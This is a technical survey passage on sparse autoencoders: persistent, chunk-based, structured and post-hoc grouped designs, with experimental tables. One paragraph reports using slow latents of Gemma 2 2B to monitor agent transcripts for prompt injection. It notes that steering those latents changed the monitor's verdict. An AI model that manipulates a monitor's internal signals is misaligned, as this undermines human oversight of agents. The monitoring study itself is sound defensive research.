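A Persistent SAE computes a new sparse code at each token with the BatchTopK rule, then mixes it with what remains from earlier tokens. If $a_j(t)$ is the new value of latent $j$, its state $h_j(t)$ is

$$h_j(t)=\kappa_j\,h_j(t-1)+(1-\kappa_j)\,a_j(t).$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states, $\hat x_t=Dh(t)+b_{\text{dec}}$. The persistence coefficient $\kappa_j$ lies between 0 and 0.999. Gradient descent trains it with the encoder and decoder on runs of 256 consecutive tokens. A latent's coefficient rises if carrying its value forward improves later reconstructions, and falls otherwise. The method does not require labels or dividing the latents into high-level and low-level ones in advance.

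The table follows the state of a latent that fires with strength 10, either once or at every token.

| Token | $\kappa=0.9$, fires once | $\kappa=0.9$, fires every time | $\kappa=0.13$, fires once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2.71 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 3.44 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 4.10 | 0.00 |

The slow latent hardly responds to a single firing. It needs 22 tokens of steady firing to reach 90% of full strength, and takes as long to lose 90% of it once the firing stops. It would therefore register a new speaker late and keep signalling the old one for a while. The coefficients are fixed after training, so a state cannot reset at a boundary and can only fade.

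Separate coefficients also suit multidimensional features poorly. Suppose two latents are coordinates in one plane, have coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5, and both fire once with strength 10. Their states are $(1, 5)$ at first and $(0.73, 0.63)$ three tokens later. The angle in the plane changes from 79° to 41° although no new information has arrived. A group would need to share one coefficient across its latents to keep its direction as it fades.

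### How long the latents last

On Pythia-160M, the median coefficient was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile was 0.44, so even a latent slower than 95% of the dictionary loses more than half its state at each token. Starting the coefficients at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 made little difference to the result. The median ranged only from 0.12 to 0.15 across training sequence lengths of 32 to 512 tokens.

When all latents shared one coefficient, its learned value was about 0.04, which is almost no persistence. With 100 coefficients, each shared by a fixed set of latents, the 95th percentile was 0.18, compared with 0.44 when each latent had its own coefficient. This supports the objection to a single smoothness rule, since a few latents benefit from persistence that would harm the rest.

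Larger models had higher coefficients, with a median of 0.34 for Pythia-12B. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may track longer dependencies. But every SAE had 16,384 latents and added about 20 per token. Those limits may constrain a larger model more, which would make values carried over from earlier tokens more useful.

A document's topic usually lasts much longer than these timescales. Luo and colleagues list five latents from the slowest 1% on Gemma, for subjects such as cosmology and ethnic conflict. Their coefficients are between 0.77 and 0.92, so their states halve in about three to eight tokens. Such latents must fire repeatedly to represent a topic for hundreds of tokens. The timescales are probably short because Gemma's activations already contain the earlier context, so the encoder can detect the topic again at many tokens and gains little from storing it.

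### Comparison with ordinary SAEs

The next table compares Persistent SAEs with the two baselines. "Largest 20" is the variance explained when the decoder may use only the 20 largest values at each token. Lower smoothness scores mean steadier codes.

| Model and method | Variance explained | Largest 20 | Smoothness | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 94% | 92.9% | 0.15 | 0.91 |
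| Pythia, Matryoshka | 92% | 90.7% | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| Pythia, Persistent | 93% | 92.1% | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | 73% | 71.7% | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | 72% | 69.4% | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, Persistent | 73% | 68.9% | 0.12 | 0.85 |

The Persistent SAE reconstructs about as well as the baselines, but its decoder normally uses around 500 nonzero states, while theirs use about 20 latents. When restricted to its 20 largest states, it reconstructs slightly worse than both baselines on Gemma. This restriction puts the Persistent SAE at some disadvantage because it was not trained that way, and with 40 states it makes up most of the difference.

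The codes are steadier largely because the update rule multiplies every change by $1-\kappa_j$. Before this averaging, the slowest latents are less steady than those of the baselines. They are also harder to explain from single tokens. On Gemma, the explanation score was 0.79 for the slowest 1% of latents and 0.89 for the fastest half.

A more informative test is whether the slow latents encode a text's subject. Luo and colleagues joined passages from exam questions on different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the current subject at each token. They also added averaging to an already trained BatchTopK SAE. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect classifier. The 1% of latents was chosen at random in the first two rows and was the slowest 1% in the others.

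| Codes from Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | Subject, 1% of latents | Subject, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with $\kappa=0.9$ | 33% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, coefficients learned afterwards | 73% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Simple averaging identified the subject best when the whole dictionary was available, but it ruined the reconstruction. Joint training concentrates information about the subject in the slowest latents. The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's latents (164) did nearly as well as the full set, whereas a random 1% scored only 0.56. A fairer baseline would average the 1% of BatchTopK latents that were most persistent by the measure from the first test.

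Luo and colleagues also tested the slow latents on prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions for an AI agent. They ran Gemma 2 2B on transcripts of another model's work and trained a classifier on the codes at the end of the untrusted text. Up to 350 tokens later, the slow latents still gave a usable signal, while fast latents and ordinary SAEs had fallen towards chance accuracy. The test used only failed attacks, so the classifier could not rely on a harmful action by the agent.

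Storage alone probably doesn't explain this, because even with a coefficient of 0.99, only 3% of a state remains after 350 tokens. Luo and colleagues think the same latents also fire again later. If so, averaged BatchTopK codes might do as well. Steering along the slow latents changed Gemma's judgement of whether an injection had occurred, but Gemma was the monitoring model, not the agent under attack.

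The Persistent SAE also reconstructed Gemma's activations better than Temporal Feature Analysis, the attention-based method, which explained 62% of the variance. *Priors in Time* had found that this method matched BatchTopK. Luo and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis on half as many tokens, so the gap may be due more to training than to the two designs.

### One code for a whole passage

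Another way to use a sequence is to give a whole passage a single code. The chunk-based SAEs of Wang and colleagues, which outperformed T-SAEs at matching passages and detecting backtracking, work on spans of 32 to 512 tokens from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. There are three versions:

- Mean-Chunk encodes a span's average activation and reconstructs that average.
- Cross-Chunk encodes the average of one span and predicts the average of the next, and also the reverse.
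- Joint-Chunk reconstructs a span from all the latents and predicts its neighbour from the first half of them.

Qwen processes the two spans separately, so attention cannot copy information from one span into the code for the other. Cross-Chunk's predictions therefore cannot rely on such copying, unlike those of Temporal Feature Analysis.

Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents from each SAE and checked whether the contexts that activated each latent most strongly shared a meaning that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could not explain. This was true of 34.8% of Mean-Chunk latents and 17.2% of BatchTopK latents. Mean-Chunk only reconstructs its input and does not predict neighbouring text, so averaging alone seems to produce more latents of this kind.

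In an average over a span of 128 tokens, a feature with strength 10 at a single token contributes about 0.08, and the code cannot indicate where it occurred. A brief negation could disappear unless it also changes the activations of later tokens. The span length also sets a single timescale for every latent, a restriction that Persistent SAEs remove.

### Regions of an image

Neighbouring positions also matter in images and video. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* measured the correlation between a latent's values in consecutive frames. For DINOv2, an image model applied frame by frame, the correlation was 0.435 in the original activations but 0.277 in the codes of a TopK SAE, because small changes can alter which latents make the top $k$. The contrastive term raised the codes' correlation to 0.299 at the standard setting. A stronger setting combined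 with nested dictionaries raised it to 0.462, making the codes steadier than the activations. The method pairs patches at the same place in consecutive frames, which may show different objects if the camera moves.

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) grouped the patches of still images into regions that depend on the image. They trained a Structured SAE on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that processes images and text. For each pair of patches, they calculated a distance that is small if the patches attend strongly to each other, and reduced it slightly if the patches are close together in the image. A clustering algorithm starts with each patch as its own region and merges the closest regions under this distance until 20 remain.

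Two penalties then act on the codes. Let $z_{ij}$ be the value of latent $j$ at patch $i$, and let $s_{gj}=\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}z_{ij}^2}$ be the latent's total strength in region $g$. With $G$ regions and $M$ latents, the penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}=\frac1G\sum_g\sum_j s_{gj},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{excl}}=\frac1M\sum_j\Big(\sum_g s_{gj}\Big)^2 .$$

In practice, Liao and colleagues replace each value with 1 if the latent is active and 0 if not, so the penalties depend only on which latents are active. Four patches in a region add 2 to the inner sum of the group penalty if the same latent is active on all of them, and 4 if a different latent is active on each. The exclusive penalty discourages a latent from appearing in several regions. A latent active on eight patches of one region adds 8 to the sum, but one active on four patches in each of two regions adds 16. This rule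 is doubtful for an image of two dogs, because a latent for dogs should be active in both regions.

The Structured SAE's group penalty has the same form as the group lasso, but it groups a single latent's activations across several patches, so that one latent can cover a whole object. Subspace methods instead group several latents at a single patch, so that together they can describe one feature. Each latent in the Structured SAE still has a single direction, and no term in the loss joins two latents into a plane, so the model could tile a circular feature just as an ordinary SAE does.

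Liao and colleagues measured overlap as the number of patches in both a latent's active area and a region, divided by the number in either. At layer 15, average overlap with the best-matching region was 0.594 for the Structured SAE and 0.516 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The Structured SAE also used 180 to 215 latents per token instead of 256 and still explained over 99% of the variance. However, the test regions come from the same clustering that the training penalties use, so the overlap mainly confirms that training worked. Regions outlined by people would provide a more independent test.

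Their separate tests of each penalty cast doubt on the main aim, which is for patches in the same region to share latents. The last column gives the average overlap between the sets of latents active at two patches in the same region.

| Penalties | Latent area and region | Latents shared within a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
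| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The group penalty alone increased sharing only slightly, and the full method led to less sharing than the ordinary SAE. Most of the improvement in matching image regions comes from the exclusive penalty, which probably removes latents that were active across much of the image and were therefore shared by neighbouring patches.

The dictionary also covers text, although the penalties apply only to image patches. Among latents that respond to both images and text, the share with matching meanings in the two rose at all four layers tested, for example from 32.7% to 36.6% at layer 10. But the share of interpretable latents that respond to both fell from 77% to 48% at that layer. The product of these two shares, which gives the share of interpretable latents with matching meanings in images and text, fell from about 25% to 18%. The product also fell at layers 15 and 20,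 but rose slightly at layer 5.

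## Grouping after training, and the cost of building the structure in

Group-sparse and temporal autoencoders impose structure during training. The main alternative is post-hoc grouping, in which researchers train a plain SAE and then look for latents that belong together. This works on already published SAEs and allows groups of any size. But it can only group the latents that training produced, so a latent that mixes two features stays mixed.

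### Clustering by direction

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles this way, in three steps:

1. Connect every pair of latents whose decoder directions have a cosine above a threshold, and treat each connected set as a cluster. (They also tried spectral clustering.)
2. Rebuild each activation from one cluster's latents alone, skipping activations on which none of them fires.
3. Find the principal components of these partial reconstructions and look for shapes such as circles in the planes they span.

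The circles usually appeared in the plane of the second and third components. The first component mostly tracked how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

To automate the last step, Engels and colleagues scored up to four planes per cluster with the separability and mixture indices and averaged the results. Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. When they combined the two indices differently, the months cluster fell to 105th. The scores narrow the search a good deal, but a person still has to judge the candidates. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether some other high-scoring clusters were real features they had failed to interpret.

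The method relies on tiling, in which an SAE learns many directions in a feature's plane, with high cosines between neighbours. Engels and colleagues argue that a large SAE should do this for a circle because a sparsity penalty discourages a two-latent basis. With a threshold of 0.5, eight latents spaced evenly around a circle would form one cluster, because neighbours have a cosine of 0.71. Five latents would not, because the cosine drops to 0.31. Two perpendicular latents can capture the whole circle, but their cosine is zero, so the method misses the feature when the SAE represents it most compactly.

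*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this point for latents from two different SAEs. Two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and identical firing patterns, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. The same can happen within one SAE. A grouping method therefore has to choose whether to compare latents by direction or by firing pattern.

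### Clustering by firing patterns

In their work on manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues use firing patterns. Simple counts of how often two latents fire together are misleading, because a latent that fires on nearly every token fires alongside everything. They instead fit an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be $1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity the probability

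$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures whether latents $i$ and $j$ fire together more or less than expected, given all the other latents.

For two latents, the coupling is $J=\tfrac14\ln\frac{p_{\text{both}}\,p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{only }1}\,p_{\text{only }2}}$. The table gives $J$ for two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens.

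| Relationship | Both fire | Exactly one fires | Neither fires | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 18% | 81% | 0 |
| Often together | 5% | 10% | 85% | 0.71 |
| Rarely together | 0.1% | 19.8% | 80.1% | −0.63 |

If one latent fires on 90% of tokens and the other fires independently, the coupling is again zero, even though the common latent fires on 90% of the tokens where the other does.

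The sign of the coupling indicates how the SAE has represented a manifold. Couplings are positive between latents that form a basis, which fire together, and negative between latents that each cover a separate patch, which exclude one another. A diluted manifold produces both signs. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for sets of latents with strong couplings of either sign. On their synthetic manifolds, the couplings matched the true groups, and the groups reproduced the manifolds' shapes even when the SAE had not captured the manifolds compactly.

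For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared five measures of similarity on the three most useful latents for each of three concepts: colours, weekdays and temperatures. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires when the other does) separated the concepts most clearly. Cosines between decoder directions and correlations between activation strengths did not recover the three groups. The test covered only nine latents, which the researchers had selected using labels, so it provides little evidence about how the measures would perform in a search through a whole dictionary. It also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which is much simpler to compute.

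Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method without labels to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a previously unknown manifold of measurement error in scientific text. They still describe grouping after training as a workaround. Many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the couplings, and the quality of the latents limits the quality of the groups.

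Couplings also leave it unclear what a group represents. The model removes indirect links, such as a correlation between two latents that arises only because both fire with a third, but it keeps direct ones. If two unrelated features often appear in the same text, their latents can have a positive coupling, as two coordinates of a plane can. Latents for different breeds of dog exclude one another, as latents that tile a circle do.

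### A matched comparison

Jerpelea and Ananthram compared post-hoc grouping with built-in groups on the synthetic data they used to study splitting. The block-sparse featurizer (BSF) again had four active groups of three latents, and the plain SAE had the same number of parameters and the same limit of 12 active latents. They grouped the SAE's latents with two methods based on firing statistics. Grouping by partial correlation, which measures how two latents vary together after accounting for the others, did better than the method they call ValuePCA. The scores are the average share of variance recovered for each feature.

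| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Plain SAE, grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Plain SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On independent features, grouping latents by partial correlation closed about 70% of the gap between single latents and the BSF. Most of what the plain SAE seemed to have lost was therefore still in its dictionary, spread over several latents. Comparing a whole group with a single latent, as the concept-family test of the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) did on GPT-2, can exaggerate how much a plain SAE loses.

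When some features tended to occur together, partial correlation closed only 56% of the gap, and ValuePCA lost nearly all its advantage. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that the grouping methods merged features that fired together. The BSF was unaffected, probably because its training rewards a group for reconstructing activations well, whereas the grouping methods use firing statistics. Features in real text are correlated too, so the column for correlated features is more relevant.

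The comparison also favours the BSF because the synthetic data follow its assumptions. But Fel and colleagues report a recovery of 0.93 or more for their BSFs on similar data, so 0.77 may understate how well the method can perform. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. An equivalent test on a language model would need features whose true groups are known.

Results on real models are mixed. Before turning to BSFs, Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to recover manifolds from plain SAEs trained on vision models, using correlations and Ising-style couplings, and report little success. Bhalla and colleagues did find manifolds in Llama, but they present examples and don't report what share of the groups were meaningful. Built-in groups don't fully avoid the problem, since they can also split a feature or merge several.

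### One feature or several that occur together

The latents in a group may describe one multidimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that often occur together. Both cases can produce the same firing pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to distinguish them. The latents' values when active carry more information.

If two latents always fire together, the separability index is zero when their strengths vary independently, as those of two separate features might, and positive when their values lie around a circle. In a synthetic example of an irreducible feature, 18% of points fell in the narrow band used for the mixture index, compared with 64% in an example of a mixture.

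The indices can mislead when a common factor scales the activations of two features. If a passage's emphasis increases the activations of two otherwise unrelated features, large values of one tend to accompany large values of the other, and there may be no rotation that makes them independent. The index would then count them as one two-dimensional feature, although a researcher might prefer to describe two features with a common scale. The index can also hide the original features. Any correlated Gaussian cloud has a rotation that makes its coordinates independent, but the rotated axes need not be the directions of the features that produced it.

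Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. In an appendix, they consider one based on how the model uses the activations. Under this definition, a subspace represents a concept for some task if replacing that part of the activation with its value from another prompt always makes the model give the other prompt's answer. The concept is reducible if the subspace divides into perpendicular parts that do the same and whose effects combine separately. They do not adopt this definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, which rules out an unsupervised search.

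A similar experiment would change one coordinate while holding the other at several values. The effect should usually be similar each time if the model uses two separate features, but it depends on the other coordinate if the model uses an angle. For example, moving the first coordinate from 1 to −1 turns the angle by 180° when the second is 0, but by only 90° when the second is 1. The weekday interventions in Mistral 7B, where the answer followed the angle, are evidence that the model uses an angle. However, a model can also combine two separate features nonlinearly, so one task would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

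Context can create a similar confusion. An activation for "Monday" might lie between the usual positions of Monday and Tuesday because the text refers to a time between them, or because the surrounding words have shifted it for an unrelated reason. Moving around the ring takes every day towards its successor, whereas a fixed shift moves all seven days in the same direction, which takes some towards their successors and others towards their predecessors.

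*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses this difference to test natural text. The researchers collected 49,678 excerpts that end in a weekday and used about a third of them to locate the weekday subspace. In each remaining excerpt, they replaced the last word with each day in turn and recorded the seven activations. Because the preceding words are identical, any movement shared by all seven must come from the context. Engels and colleagues plotted artificial phrases, such as "very late on Monday", which cannot show how often ordinary text moves a weekday around the ring.

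### Why reconstruction cannot rank the methods

Reconstruction error alone is a poor basis for choosing between a plain and a grouped dictionary. A code that activates 20 groups of six latents uses 120 latents, and a plain SAE can choose any 120. If both methods have the same decoder directions and can use negative values, the best plain code is therefore at least as accurate as the best grouped code, even if the grouping is exactly right. Larger groups and dictionaries also reduce the error, whether or not they match the model's features.

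Fel and colleagues therefore measure how many bits it would take to transmit an activation with a chosen amount of error, $\delta$. With $k$ of $G$ groups active, the description length is

$$L_\delta(x)=\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L_\delta(z)+L_\delta(r)+\frac1N L(D).$$

The four terms cover different parts of the message:

- $\log_2\binom{G}{k}$ is the number of bits needed to name the active groups.
- $L_\delta(z)$ covers the values of the latents in those groups. A coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits, or none if its variance is below $\delta$.
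- $L_\delta(r)$ covers what the reconstruction missed, using the same formula for each direction of the residual.
- $L(D)$ is the cost of the dictionary, which $N$ activations share. For 8,192 groups of three directions in 768 dimensions and 100 million activations, it comes to only 2.5 bits each.

Fel and colleagues applied this measure to 288 autoencoders trained on DINOv3, with group sizes from 1 to 32. With $\delta$ set at 20% of the activations' variance, the Grassmannian BSF at its best group size (two to four) used fewer bits than its single-direction version for every number of groups and active groups tested.

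The plots behind this result keep the number of groups and the number of active groups fixed. Moving from single latents to groups of three therefore triples both the dictionary size and the number of active latents, while the number of bits needed to identify the active set stays the same. The improvement shows that the smaller residual more than made up for the extra values, but a plain SAE with three times as many latents might have improved too. Comparing 4,096 groups of four, with eight active, against 16,384 single latents, with 32 active, would separate the effect of grouping from that of size. Identifying the active set takes 81 bits for the groups and 330 for the single latents. The experiment's range of settings includes both sizes.

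### Naming the active set in SASA

The comparison of SASA with plain SAEs on GPT-2 did match the number of directions, so it gives a cleaner example of this saving. A plain SAE activates 120 of 24,576 latents. Listing them in order would take about $120\log_2 24{,}576\approx1{,}750$ bits. The order carries no information, and there are $120!$ ways to arrange the list, so we can subtract $\log_2 120!\approx660$ bits. The exact number of bits is

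$$\log_2\binom{24{,}576}{120}\approx1{,}089.$$

SASA activates 20 of 4,096 groups. The same calculation gives about 240 bits for an ordered list, minus 61 for the order:

$$\log_2\binom{4{,}096}{20}\approx179.$$

SASA therefore saves about 910 bits per activation on naming the active set, even though both codes contain 120 values.

The calculation omits the residual, which matters because SASA preserves GPT-2's predictions less well. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so if SASA's residual had about five times the variance in every dimension, transmitting it would take $\tfrac{768}{2}\log_2 5\approx890$ more bits and cancel nearly all the saving. If the increase were smaller, or confined to a few dimensions, SASA would still need fewer bits. The residual's variance can't be determined from the loss in prediction quality, so the reported scores alone don't show whether SASA saves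 bits overall.

The 120 values can also differ in how many bits they take to transmit. SASA's latents can be negative, and transmitting their signs takes up to 120 bits that a code with only positive latents would not need.

More importantly, the formula treats every set of 120 latents as equally likely. Real latents fire at very different rates, and many fire together, so an efficient code would give common combinations shorter labels. In an extreme case, if a plain SAE's latents always fired in 4,096 fixed sets of six, anyone who knew the sets could name the active ones in 179 bits, the same as for SASA. The figure of 1,089 bits therefore applies to a plain SAE whose latents haven't been grouped. A fairer test of built-in structure would group the plain latents first and then compute the description length, including the bits needed to list the groups.

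Even a complete description length would measure compactness rather than interpretability. A group that combines sports, championships and awards may take few bits to transmit and still be difficult to explain.

### What each prior costs

The table lists what each method requires beyond a plain SAE with the same number of decoder directions. These requirements are inferred from the methods' designs and training set-ups, not from timings.

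| Method | Weights | Order of training data | Earlier tokens needed to encode | Main extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc grouping | Same | Any | No | Similarity measure, threshold |
| SASA | Same | Any | No | Group size, rank penalty |
| Grassmannian BSF | About half | Any | No | Group size |
| Temporal SAE | Same | Pairs of tokens | No | Share of high-level latents, weight of temporal term |
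| Persistent SAE | One more per latent | Runs of tokens | Yes | Length of runs |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Adds an attention layer | Whole sequences | Yes | Design of attention layer |

Grouping adds almost no weights or computation. With 24,576 directions on GPT-2 Small, a plain SAE and SASA both have about 38 million encoder and decoder weights. A Grassmannian BSF of that size would have about 19 million, because its encoder reuses the decoder's weights. Its training must make the directions in each group perpendicular again, but doing so every 20 steps takes a tiny share of the arithmetic when each step processes 8,192 activations. Tournament Top-K, which stops overlapping groups from being active together, needs more computation because it compares groups with one another, and a dictionary of 4,096 groups has 8.4 million pairs.

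Post-hoc grouping avoids training a new autoencoder, but it needs another pass through the data to record which latents fire. An SAE with 32,768 latents also has about 537 million pairs to consider. Researchers can try several groupings on the same records, whereas changing the group size of a BSF requires retraining it.

Retraining to compare group sizes is probably the largest practical drawback of built-in groups. Fel and colleagues trained 96 versions of each BSF variant to cover nine group sizes, four dictionary sizes and four levels of sparsity, leaving out the largest combinations. Covering the same dictionary sizes and sparsity levels with single latents would have taken 16. A researcher can avoid the extra training by using groups of three or four without a search, but the best size for DINOv3 may not suit another model.

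Dalili and Mahdavi argue that groups could reduce the data needed, because a finely tiled feature has many latents and a researcher has to see each of them fire. If 158 latents cover a circle and fire equally often, it takes about 890 examples on average to see them all. Two noise-free points in different directions determine the circle's plane. The advantage is smaller for real SAEs, which seldom tile so finely, and noise increases how many examples both methods need.

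Temporal methods have the opposite problem, since they restrict how training can mix the data. Neighbouring activations are similar, so a batch of consecutive tokens contains less variety than a shuffled batch of the same size. Suppose the correlation between values is 0.5 for neighbours and halves with each further step. Averaging over 256 consecutive tokens then estimates the mean only as precisely as averaging over about 85 independent ones. The Temporal SAE largely avoids this by shuffling pairs of tokens, while the other two temporal methods need longer stretches. Training can still mix many stretches in one batch, but this requires larger batches or less context in each stretch.

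**Encoding.** A plain SAE, a group-sparse autoencoder and a Temporal SAE can all encode a single stored activation. A Persistent SAE also needs the state left by earlier tokens. If it starts partway through a text, the effect of the missing state fades with each token, falling to 1% after about 55 tokens for a latent with a persistence coefficient of 0.92. Temporal Feature Analysis compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes roughly 125,000 comparisons for a text of 500 tokens and four times as many for 1,000. The need for earlier tokens matters most when researchers search a large collection of stored activations for examples of one feature, because they must also store and process the surrounding text.

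A plain latent has only a strength, so researchers can describe it by listing the text that activates it most. A group also has a position in its subspace, so researchers also have to explain how that position varies. SASA's lower explanation scores on GPT-2 may reflect this difficulty. Persistent SAEs and the predictable part of Temporal Feature Analysis are hard to describe because both have far more nonzero entries at each token than a plain SAE. Post-hoc grouping has an advantage because researchers can study a group's geometry and still describe each latent by its own direction and examples.
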